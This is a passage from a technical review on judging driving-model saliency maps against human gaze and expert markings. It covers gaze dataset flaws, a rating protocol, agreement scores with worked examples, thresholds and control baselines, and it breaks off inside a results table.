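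A gaze map includes things that had no effect on the driving and leaves out things that did. An eye tracker records one point at a time, but a driver can look at the car ahead and still notice a pedestrian in peripheral vision. Xia and colleagues call this covert attention and give it as one of their reasons for recording gaze in a laboratory instead of a car. *MEDIRL* (2019) makes the same argument for its own laboratory dataset of rear-end collisions. If a planner brakes for that pedestrian and the saliency map highlights the pedestrian, the saliency map is correct but will score lower when compared with the driver's gaze map.

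The recordings have technical faults too. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2024), in *Data Limitations for Modeling Top-Down Effects on Drivers' Attention*, audited four gaze datasets, including DR(eye)VE and BDD-A. They found that:

- blinks and rapid eye movements, during which people see very little, make up 27% of the DR(eye)VE gaze data;
- software has to transfer each gaze point from the glasses to the roof camera's picture, and in more than 13% of frames some points land far off, half of them by over 200 pixels in an image 1,920 pixels wide;
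- the errors grow at night and towards the edges of the picture, which is where drivers look when they turn;
- no camera in the four datasets covers more than 120 degrees, whereas human vision spans about 200 degrees even without a turn of the head.

These faults are worst at junctions. A driver who looks left through the side window for oncoming traffic is doing what an instructor would want, but the camera image doesn't cover that area, so the driver's gaze there can't be compared with a saliency map.

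### Gaze in the laboratory and the simulator

Xia and colleagues showed 1,232 short clips of braking in busy places to participants, who pressed a key whenever they would have warned a student driver. At least four people watched each clip, and the researchers averaged their gaze. Averaging removes many of the stray glances and can show several important objects at once, because people look at them in different orders. When the researchers repeated the procedure with 200 clips from DR(eye)VE, the laboratory gaze maps covered more of the cars, pedestrians and cyclists than the original driver's gaze had.

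However, the participants weren't driving. *CoCAtt* (2021) calls the BDD-A gaze data "less credible" for this reason, and *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) adds that a laboratory can't fully reproduce the way drivers respond in real traffic. Kotseruba and Tsotsos compared drivers' gaze from DR(eye)VE with laboratory gaze for the same videos from another dataset, MAAD. The two were similar where the driver had right of way but differed where the driver had to yield. At one three-way junction, the driver repeatedly checked the road joining from the side. The laboratory viewers couldn't see down that road, so they had little reason to look there and instead looked at the middle of the screen or at passing vehicles.

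A driving simulator is a compromise between the two. For *DriverGaze360*, the most recent of these datasets, Govil, Stricker and Rambach put 19 licensed drivers with at least three years' experience in a cockpit with a steering wheel, pedals, three large screens and two simulated mirrors, and told them to obey traffic rules. The drivers explored freely, followed spoken directions, or met staged near-misses such as a half-hidden pedestrian stepping into the road. The dataset contains about nine hours of driving and a million frames that cover the full circle around the car. Looks to the rear make up 6% of the gaze, within the 5 to 10% that the paper cites for real roads.

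This is an improvement for planners with cameras on all sides, because older gaze maps don't cover four or five of the six views. But the data still record gaze, so they miss covert attention, and drivers in a simulator face no physical danger from a crash. The conversion from gaze to objects is also generous, since it counts any road user, sign or traffic light that overlaps the bright part of the gaze map as attended. A parked car just behind a pedestrian can therefore count because the driver looked at the pedestrian.

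Gaze data depend as much on the instruction viewers receive as on the equipment. Before their main experiment, the *HSI* researchers had 20 people look at 160 photographs twice, first freely and then while explaining the label. The participants' gaze concentrated on fewer features the second time. Liu and colleagues used gaze from people searching a road scene for vehicles, which is a suitable reference for a detector but would be a poor one for a planner.

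### Why a displayed map invites approval

Rating a finished map takes little effort because no one has to draw anything. Raters typically judge whether the map looks reasonable or say how much they trust it.

An expert rating a saliency map looks where it highlights and then supplies the reason for the highlight herself. In a constructed example, a map for braking highlights the red light and a length of kerb. The expert thinks of the stop line, which begins at that kerb, and gives the map four points out of five. If she had marked the scene before seeing the map, she would have outlined the light and the cyclist waiting beside it. Comparing her marks with the map would then show that it highlights the kerb, which she did not mark, and misses the cyclist. When she only rates the map, she may never notice the cyclist, because that part of the picture is dark.

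Asking experts to mark the important regions of a scene before they see the saliency map is stricter than asking them to rate the map, because the map can't influence their marks. Researchers can also reuse the same marks for every attribution method and every later version of the model, whereas each new map needs new ratings. Neither method tests faithfulness, which is whether the map shows what the model actually relied on.

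Relying on ratings also means assuming, as Müller and colleagues point out, that people know what information they need and can tell whether a map provides it. Two online tests by Xia and colleagues give some reason to doubt this. Participants watched a clip with two different heatmaps and chose the one closer to where a good driver would look. They preferred laboratory gaze to the real driver's gaze in 71% of 736 trials, but preferred it to the output of a network trained to imitate laboratory gaze in only 59% of 462 trials. The network's output therefore came closer to people's idea of good driving than the real driver's gaze did. This comparison is rough because the two tests used different clips, but the raters were clearly judging against an ideal.

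### Predicting what the model will do

A more demanding task is to have people use a saliency map to predict a model's behaviour. If they learn something about the model from the map, their predictions should improve.

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared this task with ratings and mathematical scores in an experiment with 166 participants. The participants were graduates in information or communication technology, chosen as likely future assessors of AI models. The model was a photo classifier, not a driving model. Each person saw maps from only one method: Grad-CAM, LIME or guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that passes only positive gradients back through the network and mostly highlights edges.

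In each of 12 rounds, participants saw three photographs of one class with their maps. They estimated what percentage of that class the classifier got right, and then said which of six further images it would classify correctly. At the end they rated their trust and satisfaction on five-point scales.

| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the maps (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
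| Average error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions for single images | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Best result on the seven mathematical scores | 2 | 4 | 1 |

None of the differences in trust or satisfaction ratings between the methods was statistically significant. People who used Grad-CAM estimated the classifier's accuracy best. On single images, they did better than people who used LIME, but not clearly better than those who used guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation did best on the mathematical scores, which covered faithfulness, stability, conciseness and overlap with the labelled object. Some of these scores were negatively related to how well people judged the classifier. For example, among people who used LIME, maps with better insertion scores went with worse estimates of its accuracy.

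The maps received satisfaction ratings close to 4 out of 5, but people using them were wrong about nearly 40% of the images, compared with about 50% for random guessing. This is a good reason not to treat satisfaction as evidence of understanding. The ranking of the methods is less certain, because Grad-CAM's maps lay over a clearly visible photograph, LIME's over a faint one and guided backpropagation's over none, which may have made Grad-CAM easier to use. The experiment also had no group without maps, so it can't show how much of the participants' success came from the photographs alone.

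A driving study could show engineers several of a model's braking decisions with their saliency maps, then ask whether the model would still brake if a van were removed from the scene. It would need a control group that sees no maps, because most people can guess what a car will do at a red light without one.

### A protocol for collecting judgements

Ordinary driving footage is mostly uneventful. Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that in 81% of DR(eye)VE frames the car is keeping its speed and lane, standing still or speeding up. Turns and lane changes make up no more than 7% of any dataset for which they counted actions. A study that used a random sample would therefore mostly test whether a saliency map highlights the road ahead. Xu and colleagues dealt with this by accepting only clips with at least five pedestrians or riders and more than five vehicles. But crowding is only one kind of difficulty,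 and their filter would exclude an empty junction with a hidden side road.

Zadeh and colleagues used language models to sort BDD-X explanations into 32 driving contexts, such as obeying a signal or following another vehicle. Two experts independently labelled a sample without seeing the models' labels. The models matched one expert on 90.37% of explanations and the other on 79.88%. The abstract reports 91.45%, which covers only the explanations on which the experts agreed. Where the experts first disagreed and then settled on a label in a meeting, the models matched that label 60.22% of the time. Leaving out contested cases makes any method look better, and in driving these are often scenes with more than one cause, where both experts may be right.

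A study of saliency maps for a planner could proceed like this:

1. Choose the output first and write the question to match it, for example "What in this scene makes you slow down?" for a map of planned speed.
2. Pick hard scenes on purpose: yielding, lane changes, two cues that would each be enough, a nearest vehicle that doesn't matter, and cases where the model went wrong. Keep a random sample as well and report it separately, because results from hard scenes don't describe everyday driving.
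3. Recruit people whose experience fits the question, and report their occupation, years of driving and training.
4. Show them what the model received, including the side and rear cameras, the earlier frames, the car's speed and the route instruction. Hide the saliency map and the model's decision.
5. Ask each expert what she would do before asking for reasons. If she would have driven on where the model braked, her marks can't serve as a reference for braking, and the disagreement is itself worth reporting.
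6. Let her mark empty space, such as a clear gap in the next lane, and let her answer that nothing visible explains the action.
7. Use at least three experts per scene, working separately, since two who disagree can't show which view is unusual. Store each person's marks, and add a discussed consensus only as an extra. Agreement among the experts also limits how high a map's agreement score can sensibly go.
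8. Collect ratings, if anyone wants them, only after the marks are final. Mix in some maps that belong to a different scene or model, to find out how readily the experts approve of a map that can't be right.

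## Scoring agreement between maps and experts

Once experts have marked a scene, a researcher can calculate how closely a saliency map matches their marks. The score depends on the formula as well as the map, and two reasonable formulas can rank the same two attribution methods in opposite orders. Readers therefore need to know which formula was used to interpret a score such as "0.6 agreement".

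### One case with 100 cells

In a constructed example, a researcher divides a camera frame of a junction into 100 cells. Experts mark the 10 cells that cover the traffic light and a waiting cyclist as important for braking. The saliency map gives 10 cells a score of 5 and the other 90 a score of 1. The experts marked six of the 10 cells that scored 5.

| | Bright on the map | Dim on the map |
|---|---|---|
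| Marked by the experts | 6 | 4 |
| Not marked | 4 | 86 |

The simplest score is percentage agreement, the share of cells that are either marked and bright or unmarked and dim. If an expert marks 10 of the 100 cells in a road scene, and a saliency map has 10 bright cells, 6 of them marked, agreement is (6 + 86)/100 = 92%. But 86 of the 92 matching cells are sky, buildings and empty road. A map whose 10 bright cells are all unmarked still scores 80%, and a map with no bright cells scores 90%.

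Intersection over union (IoU) leaves out the cells that are neither marked nor bright. If *E* is the set of marked cells and *M* the set of bright ones,

IoU = |*E* ∩ *M*| / |*E* ∪ *M*| = 6/14 ≈ 0.43.

The score ranges from 0 to 1, and the second map gets 0. The score doesn't show whether a map missed marked cells or covered unmarked ones. A map that covered all ten marked cells and 13 others would also score 0.43, although it misses none.

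Cohen's kappa counts all the cells but corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. The experts and the map each pick 10% of the cells, so random picks would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of them. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.82)/0.18 ≈ 0.56. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level, and negative values are worse than chance. The second map gets (0.80 − 0.82)/0.18 ≈ −0.11, and the empty map gets exactly 0.

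Kappa still depends on how much background the frame includes. If the camera also captured 300 cells of sky, all unmarked by the expert and dim in the saliency map, percentage agreement would rise to 98% and kappa to 0.59, while IoU would stay at 0.43. Kappa's estimate of chance agreement is also crude, because it assumes that a patch of sky is as likely to be picked as the car ahead.

### Other scores for marked regions

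The *pointing game* uses only the brightest point of the map. If that point lies inside the marked region, it counts as a hit, and the score is

hits / (hits + misses),

which ranges from 0 to 1. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), which introduced the game, calculates this for each object category and then averages over the categories, so that rare objects count as much as common ones. The rest of the map has no effect. A map with its brightest pixel on the traffic light and large blotches on the shop fronts scores a full hit.

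Ties for the highest score are also a problem. In the constructed case, ten cells share the highest score. The evaluation software Quantus counts a hit if any of the tied pixels lies in the region, so this map gets a hit, but a cell drawn at random from the ten would hit only 60% of the time. *Playing the network backward* (2026) examined this rule on photographs. Superpixel methods such as LIME and KernelSHAP give the same score to whole patches, so hundreds or thousands of pixels can share the highest score. Drawing a single pixel from the tied set removed most of these methods' advantage.

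The share of saliency inside the region, which *Explaining What Machines See* lists as the energy-based pointing game, uses the whole map:

share = Σ_{*i* ∈ *E*} *a*ᵢ / Σᵢ *a*ᵢ.

For the constructed map, this is (6 × 5 + 4 × 1)/(10 × 5 + 90 × 1) = 34/140 ≈ 0.24. The score ranges from 0 to 1 if no attribution is negative. Faint background values can dominate it. If the researcher sets the 90 dim cells to zero, the score rises to 30/50 = 0.60, although the bright cells are the same. The score also doesn't reveal missed objects, since a map with all its saliency on the traffic light scores 1 despite having none on the cyclist. A flat map scores the region's share of the image, which is 0.10 here but would be 0.40 for a lorry that fills 40% of the frame.

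The share is a kind of precision, which is the fraction of a classifier's positive predictions that are correct. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) adds other standard classification measures by counting negative attributions inside the target region as errors. This works only for methods that give signed scores.

Measuring how much of the object the bright pixels cover has the opposite weakness, because a map that highlights every pixel would get a perfect score. To correct for this, Mastroianni and Sager-Müller (2024), in *Validation of ML Models from the Field of XAI for Computer Vision*, subtracted the false-positive rate when they compared maps for networks that outline objects in street scenes. This lowered LIME's score from 0.64 to 0.31 for people, but only from 0.93 to 0.85 for cars.

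### Scores for gaze maps

A gaze map has no sharp border, so its scores compare values instead of regions. To continue the case, suppose that drivers' gaze falls evenly on the ten marked cells and nowhere else. Let *a*ᵢ be the saliency of cell *i* and *g*ᵢ its gaze value. Pearson correlation is

*r* = Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)(*g*ᵢ − *ḡ*) / √(Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)² · Σ(*g*ᵢ − *ḡ*)²),

where *ā* and *ḡ* are the averages. It ranges from −1 to 1 and comes to 0.56 here. It equals kappa in this case only because each map has just two values and ten bright cells. Adding a constant haze to the saliency map makes no difference. However, as Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, point out, correlation treats extra and missing bright areas alike, so a low value doesn't show which of the two went wrong.

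Spearman correlation applies the Pearson formula to the ranks of the cells instead of their values, and also ranges from −1 to 1. Stretching the map's contrast therefore doesn't change the score. But most of a road scene is unimportant, so the order of thousands of sky and asphalt pixels can outweigh the order of the few that matter.

Cosine similarity omits the step of subtracting the averages:

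cos = Σ*a*ᵢ*g*ᵢ / (√Σ*a*ᵢ² · √Σ*g*ᵢ²).

When neither map has negative values, cosine similarity ranges from 0 to 1, and it is 0.58 here. A faint background in both maps inflates it. If the gaze map also had a faint background, with values of 5 and 1 like the saliency map, the cosine similarity would be 0.81, and even the map that misses every marked cell would score 0.53. The Pearson correlation for that map would still be −0.11.

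Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence treats both maps as probability distributions. The researcher scales each to add up to 1, which gives *p*ᵢ for saliency and *q*ᵢ for gaze, and calculates

KL = Σ *q*ᵢ ln(*q*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ).

Identical maps score 0, larger values mean worse agreement, and there is no upper limit. The constructed map scores 1.67 and a flat map scores 2.30. Swapping the two maps being compared changes the result, so a paper should state which one is *p*.

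KL divergence is extremely sensitive to places where people looked but the saliency map is close to zero. If the researcher again sets the 90 dim cells to zero, four of the marked cells have no saliency and the divergence becomes infinite. Software avoids this by adding a tiny constant. With the constant that Bylinskii and colleagues use, setting the dim cells to zero worsens KL divergence from 1.67 to about 13.5, even though it improves the share of saliency from 0.24 to 0.60. Bylinskii and colleagues found the same sensitivity with real gaze. When they set a random quarter of the bright pixels in perfect maps to zero, the correlation was still 0.85, but KL divergence rose from 0 to 2.55, worse than the 2.09 of a flat map.

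Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) uses the individual gaze points instead of a blurred gaze map. The researcher subtracts the saliency map's average, divides by its standard deviation *σ*, and averages the result over the *N* points where people looked:

NSS = (1/*N*) Σₖ (*a*ₖ − *ā*) / *σ*,

where *a*ₖ is the saliency at gaze point *k*. The constructed map has an average of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 1.2, so a bright cell is worth 3 and a dim one −0.33. With one gaze point in each marked cell, NSS is (6 × 3 − 4 × 0.33)/10 ≈ 1.67. Chance is 0, and there are no fixed limits. The highest possible value depends on how concentrated the map is, so 1.67 can be good for one map and mediocre for another. NSS also needs the original gaze points. In 2017, Xia and colleagues couldn't calculate it for DR(eye)VE because the dataset's creators had not released them.

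| Score | Range | Map that shares 6 marked cells | Map that misses all 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 0 to 100% | 92% | 80% |
| Intersection over union | 0 to 1 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | −1 to 1 | 0.56 | −0.11 |
| Pointing game, one top cell drawn at random | 0 to 1 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Share of saliency inside | 0 to 1 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Pearson or Spearman correlation | −1 to 1 | 0.56 | −0.11 |
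| Cosine similarity | 0 to 1 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| KL divergence (lower is better) | 0 upwards | 1.67 | 2.64 |
| Normalised scanpath saliency | no fixed limits | 1.67 | −0.33 |

None of these scores takes distance into account. A bright spot just beside the traffic light counts as a miss, like one in the opposite corner. Earth mover's distance, which measures how far the saliency would have to move to match the gaze, distinguishes the two but takes much more computation.

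The choice of score can change which attribution method ranks highest. In *Challenging the Black Box*, Nieradzik, Sieburg-Rockel and colleagues (2024) had wood anatomists mark the features that identify a species in 270 microscope images. Plain gradients matched the experts best by Pearson correlation, though the correlation was below 0.30, while Grad-CAM matched them best by Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of KL divergence that stays between 0 and 1. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026), however, compared four models' attention maps with gaze on five scores and found that the scores largely agreed on the ranking. Reporting several scores lets readers see whether the ranking depends on the score used.

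### Scores for ratings and categories

If experts rate maps on a scale, the usual summary is the mean rating,

*R* = (1/*n*) Σ *r*ₖ,

which has the same range as the scale. Hamid and colleagues had experts rate machine-written descriptions of where a driver was looking and why. The mean rose from 1.25 to 3.27 out of 5 after they adapted the model to the task. A mean of about 3 can come from descriptions that are all passable, or from a mixture of excellent and useless ones, and a safety assessor would care greatly about the difference. The full distribution of ratings shows which it is.

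Percentage agreement on yes-or-no judgements needs a baseline. In *From Scene to Object* (2026), 20 people judged whether heatmaps came from real drivers' gaze, and they said yes to 88% of the computer-generated ones. People who said yes to nearly every map would produce the same figure, so it should be compared with the share of real gaze maps to which the participants said yes.

Kappa works for categories too, for example when two experts sort maps into "acceptable" and "unacceptable". In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) used it to check labels that language models had assigned to the written reasoning of driving models. On 200 samples, kappa between the automatic labels and a human annotator's was at least 0.949 for all four properties. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two raters.

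Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all cases fall into one category. Suppose two experts both accept 95 of 100 maps and disagree about the other five, with the first expert accepting two of them and the second accepting three. They agree on 95%, but chance agreement is 95.1%, so kappa is −0.02. The experts may well share a standard, but there are too few rejections to tell. Reporting the counts along with kappa lets readers see this.

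### Thresholds, blur and resizing

IoU and kappa need a cut-off between bright and dim, and moving it can reverse a comparison. The following constructed maps are for the same ten marked cells:

| Cells counted as bright | Map A: marked cells found | Map A: IoU | Map B: marked cells found | Map B: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.15 |
| Top 10 | 6 | 0.43 | 5 | 0.33 |
| Top 20 | 6 | 0.25 | 10 | 0.50 |

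Map A is better at finding the most important cells, and map B is better at finding all the important cells. A researcher who tried all three cut-offs could make either map look better by choosing which one to report.

A cut-off can be a share of the pixels or a fraction of the highest value, and the two can give very different results for maps with a few extreme pixels. Mastroianni and Sager-Müller counted pixels with values of at least 0.8 of the maximum. Plain gradient maps covered only 0.1% of the cars, compared with 47% for Grad-CAM. The gradient maps were by far the most concentrated, so a few very bright pixels probably pushed nearly all the others below the cut-off. The top tenth of the pixels would have been a fairer cut-off for these maps.

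Blurring a gaze map and a saliency map can raise the correlation between them when their bright areas are close but don't overlap. Suppose people looked at one cell and the saliency map's only bright cell is directly beside it. The correlation is −0.01. If both maps are blurred so that each bright cell spreads over a 3 × 3 block, six of the nine cells overlap and the correlation rises to 0.63. Some blur is justified because eye trackers have measurement error and people see more than a single point. Bylinskii and colleagues blurred gaze points by one degree of visual angle for this reason. But a fine-grained gradient map gains more from blur than a Grad-CAM map, which is already smooth. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* reports each of its simple comparison maps at the blur that suits it best, so that the choice of blur doesn't put them at a disadvantage.

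Resizing a map affects small objects most. Suppose a traffic light fills one cell with a score of 5, its neighbours score 1, and a car fills four cells with a score of 4 each. If a researcher averages the cells in blocks of four, the block with the light scores 2 and the car's block still scores 4. The highest score is now on the car, so a pointing game hit on the light becomes a miss. Maps of different sizes need a common grid, and Xia and colleagues reduced all of theirs to 64 × 36 cells. In a camera image 1,920 pixels wide, each cell would span 30 pixels, enough to cover a distant traffic light.

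### Averaging over frames

Drivers' gaze rarely leaves the centre of the road, so a map with a bright spot on the road ahead will score well on most driving footage. *Where, What, Why* (2025) found that drivers' gaze spreads towards nearby vehicles and pedestrians in safety-critical scenes, so the same map will fail there.

In a hypothetical test set of 100 frames, 95 show ordinary driving and 5 show a pedestrian stepping out. One model's maps score 0.70 for agreement with experts on the ordinary frames and 0.05 on the pedestrian frames, for a mean of 0.67. A second model's maps score 0.65 and 0.60, for a mean of 0.65. The first model has the higher mean, although its maps miss the pedestrian almost completely.

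An average over all frames can hide poor agreement on the difficult ones, which reporting those frames separately solves. Xia and colleagues singled out frames in which the gaze map differed strongly from the average for its clip (a KL divergence above 2). Their gaze-prediction network had a correlation of 0.59 with human gaze over all frames and 0.44 on these. Palazzi and colleagues also emphasised frames in which a driver's gaze left the usual central pattern for a manoeuvre. The pointing game has the same problem with photographs, since a large object is hard to miss. Plain gradients for one network hit the object in 79% of cases overall, but in 61% when the object was small and the image also contained something else.

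*Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments* (2026) compared human gaze with maps from GPT-4o. The correlation reached 0.78 in an image where the risk was in one place, and agreement was weakest where people's gaze was spread out. Scores on such images may be low because there is no single right place to look.

Video adds a further distortion, because a slow or stationary car produces many nearly identical frames. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a car that waits ten seconds at a red light. At ten frames per second, the wait contributes 100 frames, while two seconds of cruising contribute 20. They were scoring whether a driving model's written reasoning matched its action, but the arithmetic is the same for heatmaps. Their remedy is to average within each metre of road and then over all the metres:

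agreement = (1/*B*) Σ_b (agreeing frames in metre *b* / all frames in metre *b*),

where *B* is the number of metres driven. The whole wait then counts as one metre. This goes too far for some questions, since the decision to pull away from a junction also happens at a standstill.

Nguyen and colleagues also broke their results down by distance to the hazard. For one model, Alpamayo R1, reasoning and action agreed in 91% of cases when a crossing pedestrian was more than 20 metres away, 59% between 10 and 20 metres, and 40% within 10 metres. Much of the drop occurred because the car was already moving very slowly while the text still called for braking. A single average would not have shown this pattern.

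### From single images to a statement about a model

An agreement score describes one map for one image. In 2024, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, in *Explanation Alignment*, proposed turning such scores into a figure for a whole model, which developers could report next to its accuracy. The method has four steps:

1. Define the region that matters to people in each image, such as the mouth for judging whether someone is smiling.
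2. Compute a saliency map for the model's decision on each image.
3. Score each map against its region with IoU or the pointing game.
4. Average over all *N* images: EA = (1/*N*) Σ *A*ᵢ, where *A*ᵢ is the score for image *i*.

One test compared a network that had a known flaw with one that did not. Both learned to read handwritten digits with a small coloured square in the corner. During training, the square's colour matched the digit for the flawed network and was random for the other. On test images with matching colours, both were over 98% accurate. But the brightest point of the saliency map lay on the digit in only 4.8% of images for the flawed network, compared with 69.9% for the other. When the researchers randomised the colours, the flawed network's accuracy fell to 46%, which confirmed that it had relied on the square.

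The average can therefore reveal a shortcut without anyone having to guess it in advance. A moderate value is harder to interpret. In a test on smiling faces, the map's brightest point was on the mouth in only 26.3% of images for a network trained on balanced data. Bang and colleagues note that this network's maps also covered the cheeks and eyes, which are valid evidence of a smile. For three other networks, all 92 to 93% accurate, the brightest point was on the mouth in 84%, 0.2% and 39% of images. When the reference region was the skin of the face, all three scored over 99%. The score therefore depends on which of several valid regions the researcher chose as the reference.

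Agreement scores depend on the saliency method. Bang and colleagues tested 195 photo classifiers and found that average IoU ranged from 0 to 0.2 with plain gradients, and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM on the 150 models where they could use it. Transformers scored lower than convolutional networks, partly because their gradient maps tend to form rectangular patches. Bang and colleagues conclude that scores are not comparable across saliency methods or between these architectures. However, IoU and the pointing game ranked the models similarly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90.

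They describe the average as measuring how often a model decides "for the right reasons", which holds only if the maps are faithful. The coloured squares provided a separate check, but the comparison of 195 classifiers had none. The first step is also harder for a planner, because the relevant region may be a traffic light in one frame and a cyclist in the next. A driving version would need expert marks for each scene and a separate average for each kind of scene.

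### Scoring over time before an accident

*Mind the Gap* (Ryu and Wallraven, 2026), presented at the AI conference AAAI-26, scored people and models at several moments before a possible crash. The study used 100 dashcam videos, half of which ended in an accident. The six seconds before the final half-second of each video were cut into five overlapping two-second clips. Thirty licensed drivers watched all 500 clips in random order and judged whether an accident was about to happen, while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. Five vision-language models from 2025 were given the same task.

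The researchers computed attributions for the three open models by multiplying each input value by its gradient. These maps were too sparse to compare with gaze pixel by pixel, so they sorted the scene into seven categories: vehicles, people, road surfaces, signs and traffic lights, buildings, vegetation and sky. They divided the total saliency or gaze in each category by its area, ranked the categories, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau:

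τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs.

Kendall's τ ranges from −1 to 1. Seven categories form 21 pairs, so if 17 are in the same order in both rankings and 4 are reversed, τ is 13/21 ≈ 0.62. Because τ compares only the order of the categories, it can miss differences within a category. For example, vehicles can rank first in both rankings even if people watch the car that is pulling out and the model's map highlights a row of parked cars.

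The table shows prediction performance as F1 scores, which combine missed accidents and false alarms (1 is perfect). The last row shows the correlation among people's gaze maps in the accident videos.

| Seconds before the event | 6.5–4.5 | 5.5–3.5 | 4.5–2.5 | 3.5–1.5 | 2.5–0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (F1) | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (F1) | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
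| InternVL-3 (F1) | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Similarity of people's gaze | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

Gemini's average score over the five clips is only slightly lower than people's (0.57 against 0.64), but it scores higher than they do on the first clip and 0.26 lower on the last. People also came to agree more with one another, with Fleiss' kappa rising from 0.13 to 0.77. For each model, kappa across answers to six wordings of the same question stayed below 0.3.

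Ryu and Wallraven conclude that people shifted their attention in the last 3.5 seconds and that the models did not adapt. Their evidence for the shift is that the similarity between different people's gaze changed by a statistically significant amount from the third clip to the fourth, and only in the accident videos. However, the change is small, and similarity had been just as high in the second clip. The similarity measure also captures only whether people looked at the same places, not where they looked.

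The attention scores give less support for the second part. InternVL-3's ranking of the categories matched people's rankings less closely than those rankings matched one another, but this gap was the same size in all five clips. It should have grown if people had shifted their attention and the model had not. The clearest signs of a failure to adapt are the flat prediction scores and some example videos, which the researchers chose by how well the model's attention matched people's. In those videos, τ ranged from 0.62 to 0.95 when people's attention was steady and fell when they turned to something new, such as an overhead sign.

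Closer agreement with people's attention also didn't go with better predictions in the accident videos. The researchers tested three versions of the setup on accident and safe videos separately: the model alone, the model with a prompt about where to look, and the model with images brightened where people had looked. The clips that the model judged more accurately had higher agreement (τ) in only one of the six comparisons, the prompted model on safe videos, where they averaged 0.48 against 0.36 for the rest.

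## Comparing the score with control maps and with other experts

In 2017, Palazzi and colleagues averaged the gaze maps from the training drives in the DR(eye)VE dataset and used the resulting heatmap unchanged for every frame. Its correlation with drivers' gaze was 0.51, higher than the 0.44 and 0.41 of two neural networks that they retrained to predict gaze. If a planner's saliency maps also had a correlation of 0.51 on this dataset, they would match drivers' gaze no better than the fixed heatmap did.

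To interpret an agreement score, a reader needs to know the score of a control map, which is a heatmap made without the trained driving model. The reader also needs the expert ceiling, which is how well one expert agrees with the others. *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?* (2014) used similar lower and upper bounds to evaluate predictions of where people look in photographs. The lower bound was based on gaze on all the other images, and the upper bound predicted each person's gaze from everyone else's gaze on the same image.

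### Five control maps

The simplest control is a blob fixed at the centre of the frame. In the DR(eye)VE test, this blob had a correlation of 0.40 with drivers' gaze, compared with 0.51 for the average gaze map and 0.56 for the best gaze-prediction network. On frames where the driver looked away from the usual area for a manoeuvre, the blob fell to 0.26, the average map to 0.22 and the network to 0.41. The network's lead over the better control was therefore 0.15 on these frames, compared with 0.05 in the test as a whole.

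The same problem occurs with photographs. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) tested a pointing-game baseline that always points at the centre of the image. On one standard dataset, this baseline hit the object 69.6% of the time, while deconvolution, an attribution method, hit it 67.5% or 68.6% of the time, depending on the network. On a second dataset with smaller objects, the baseline hit the object only 27.8% of the time.

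An edge detector is a useful control because many gradient maps also highlight outlines, and kerbs and lane markings have strong outlines. More elaborate controls detect contrast in colour and brightness. *From Scene to Object* tested two older methods of this kind, and their correlations with gaze in normal driving were 0.09 and 0.29.

The third control highlights every object that a detector finds, all equally brightly. It is hard to beat when experts mark objects, because the detector also finds most of what they mark. If a planner's map scores only slightly higher than this control, the score does not establish that the map can distinguish a relevant object, such as a cyclist, from an irrelevant one, such as a parked van.

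For the fourth, the researcher gives the same network random weights and runs the same attribution method. Any agreement that remains comes from the image, the network's architecture and the method, not from anything the network learned. (Whether the map changes when the weights do is a separate test of faithfulness.)

The last control is a gaze predictor, a network trained to reproduce where people look. This training makes it much more likely than the other four controls to match people, but like them, it has no connection to the driving model.

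*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) shows how much such controls can change a conclusion. The study compared eight attribution methods with doctors' markings on chest X-rays, using a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision with the share of the marked area found. For collapsed lungs, the methods scored between 0.024 and 0.224. The average of all the training and validation markings, used as one fixed map, scored 0.142, and only one method was significantly better. For pneumonia, the fixed map scored 0.465, and again only one method beat it, with 0.519. SmoothGrad's pneumonia maps agreed better with the markings when the network had random weights than when it was trained.

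### Drivers' gaze and a driving network in 2021

In *Matching Representations of Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Eye Gaze for Human-Machine Interaction*, Hwu, Levy and colleagues (2021) applied several of these controls to driving. They gave VGG16, a network trained to classify photographs, a new output layer and trained that layer to predict the car's steering and speed. They then used layer-wise relevance propagation to make maps for 56,266 DR(eye)VE frames, after filtering out uneventful ones, and compared the maps with the driver's gaze.

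The control maps came from the same network without the driving training, the same network with random weights, and two methods unrelated to the network. The two methods were DeepGaze II, which predicts where people look in photographs, and spectral residual, which finds unusual patterns in an image and needs no training.

| Source of the map | Median cosine similarity | Median "Spearman correlation" |
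|---|---|---|
| Driving network | 0.0133 | 857 |
| Same network, photo-classification weights | 0.0111 | 802 |
| Same network, random weights | 0.0091 | 1,023 |
| DeepGaze II | 0.0133 | 1,578 |
| Spectral residual | 0.0062 | 1,222 |

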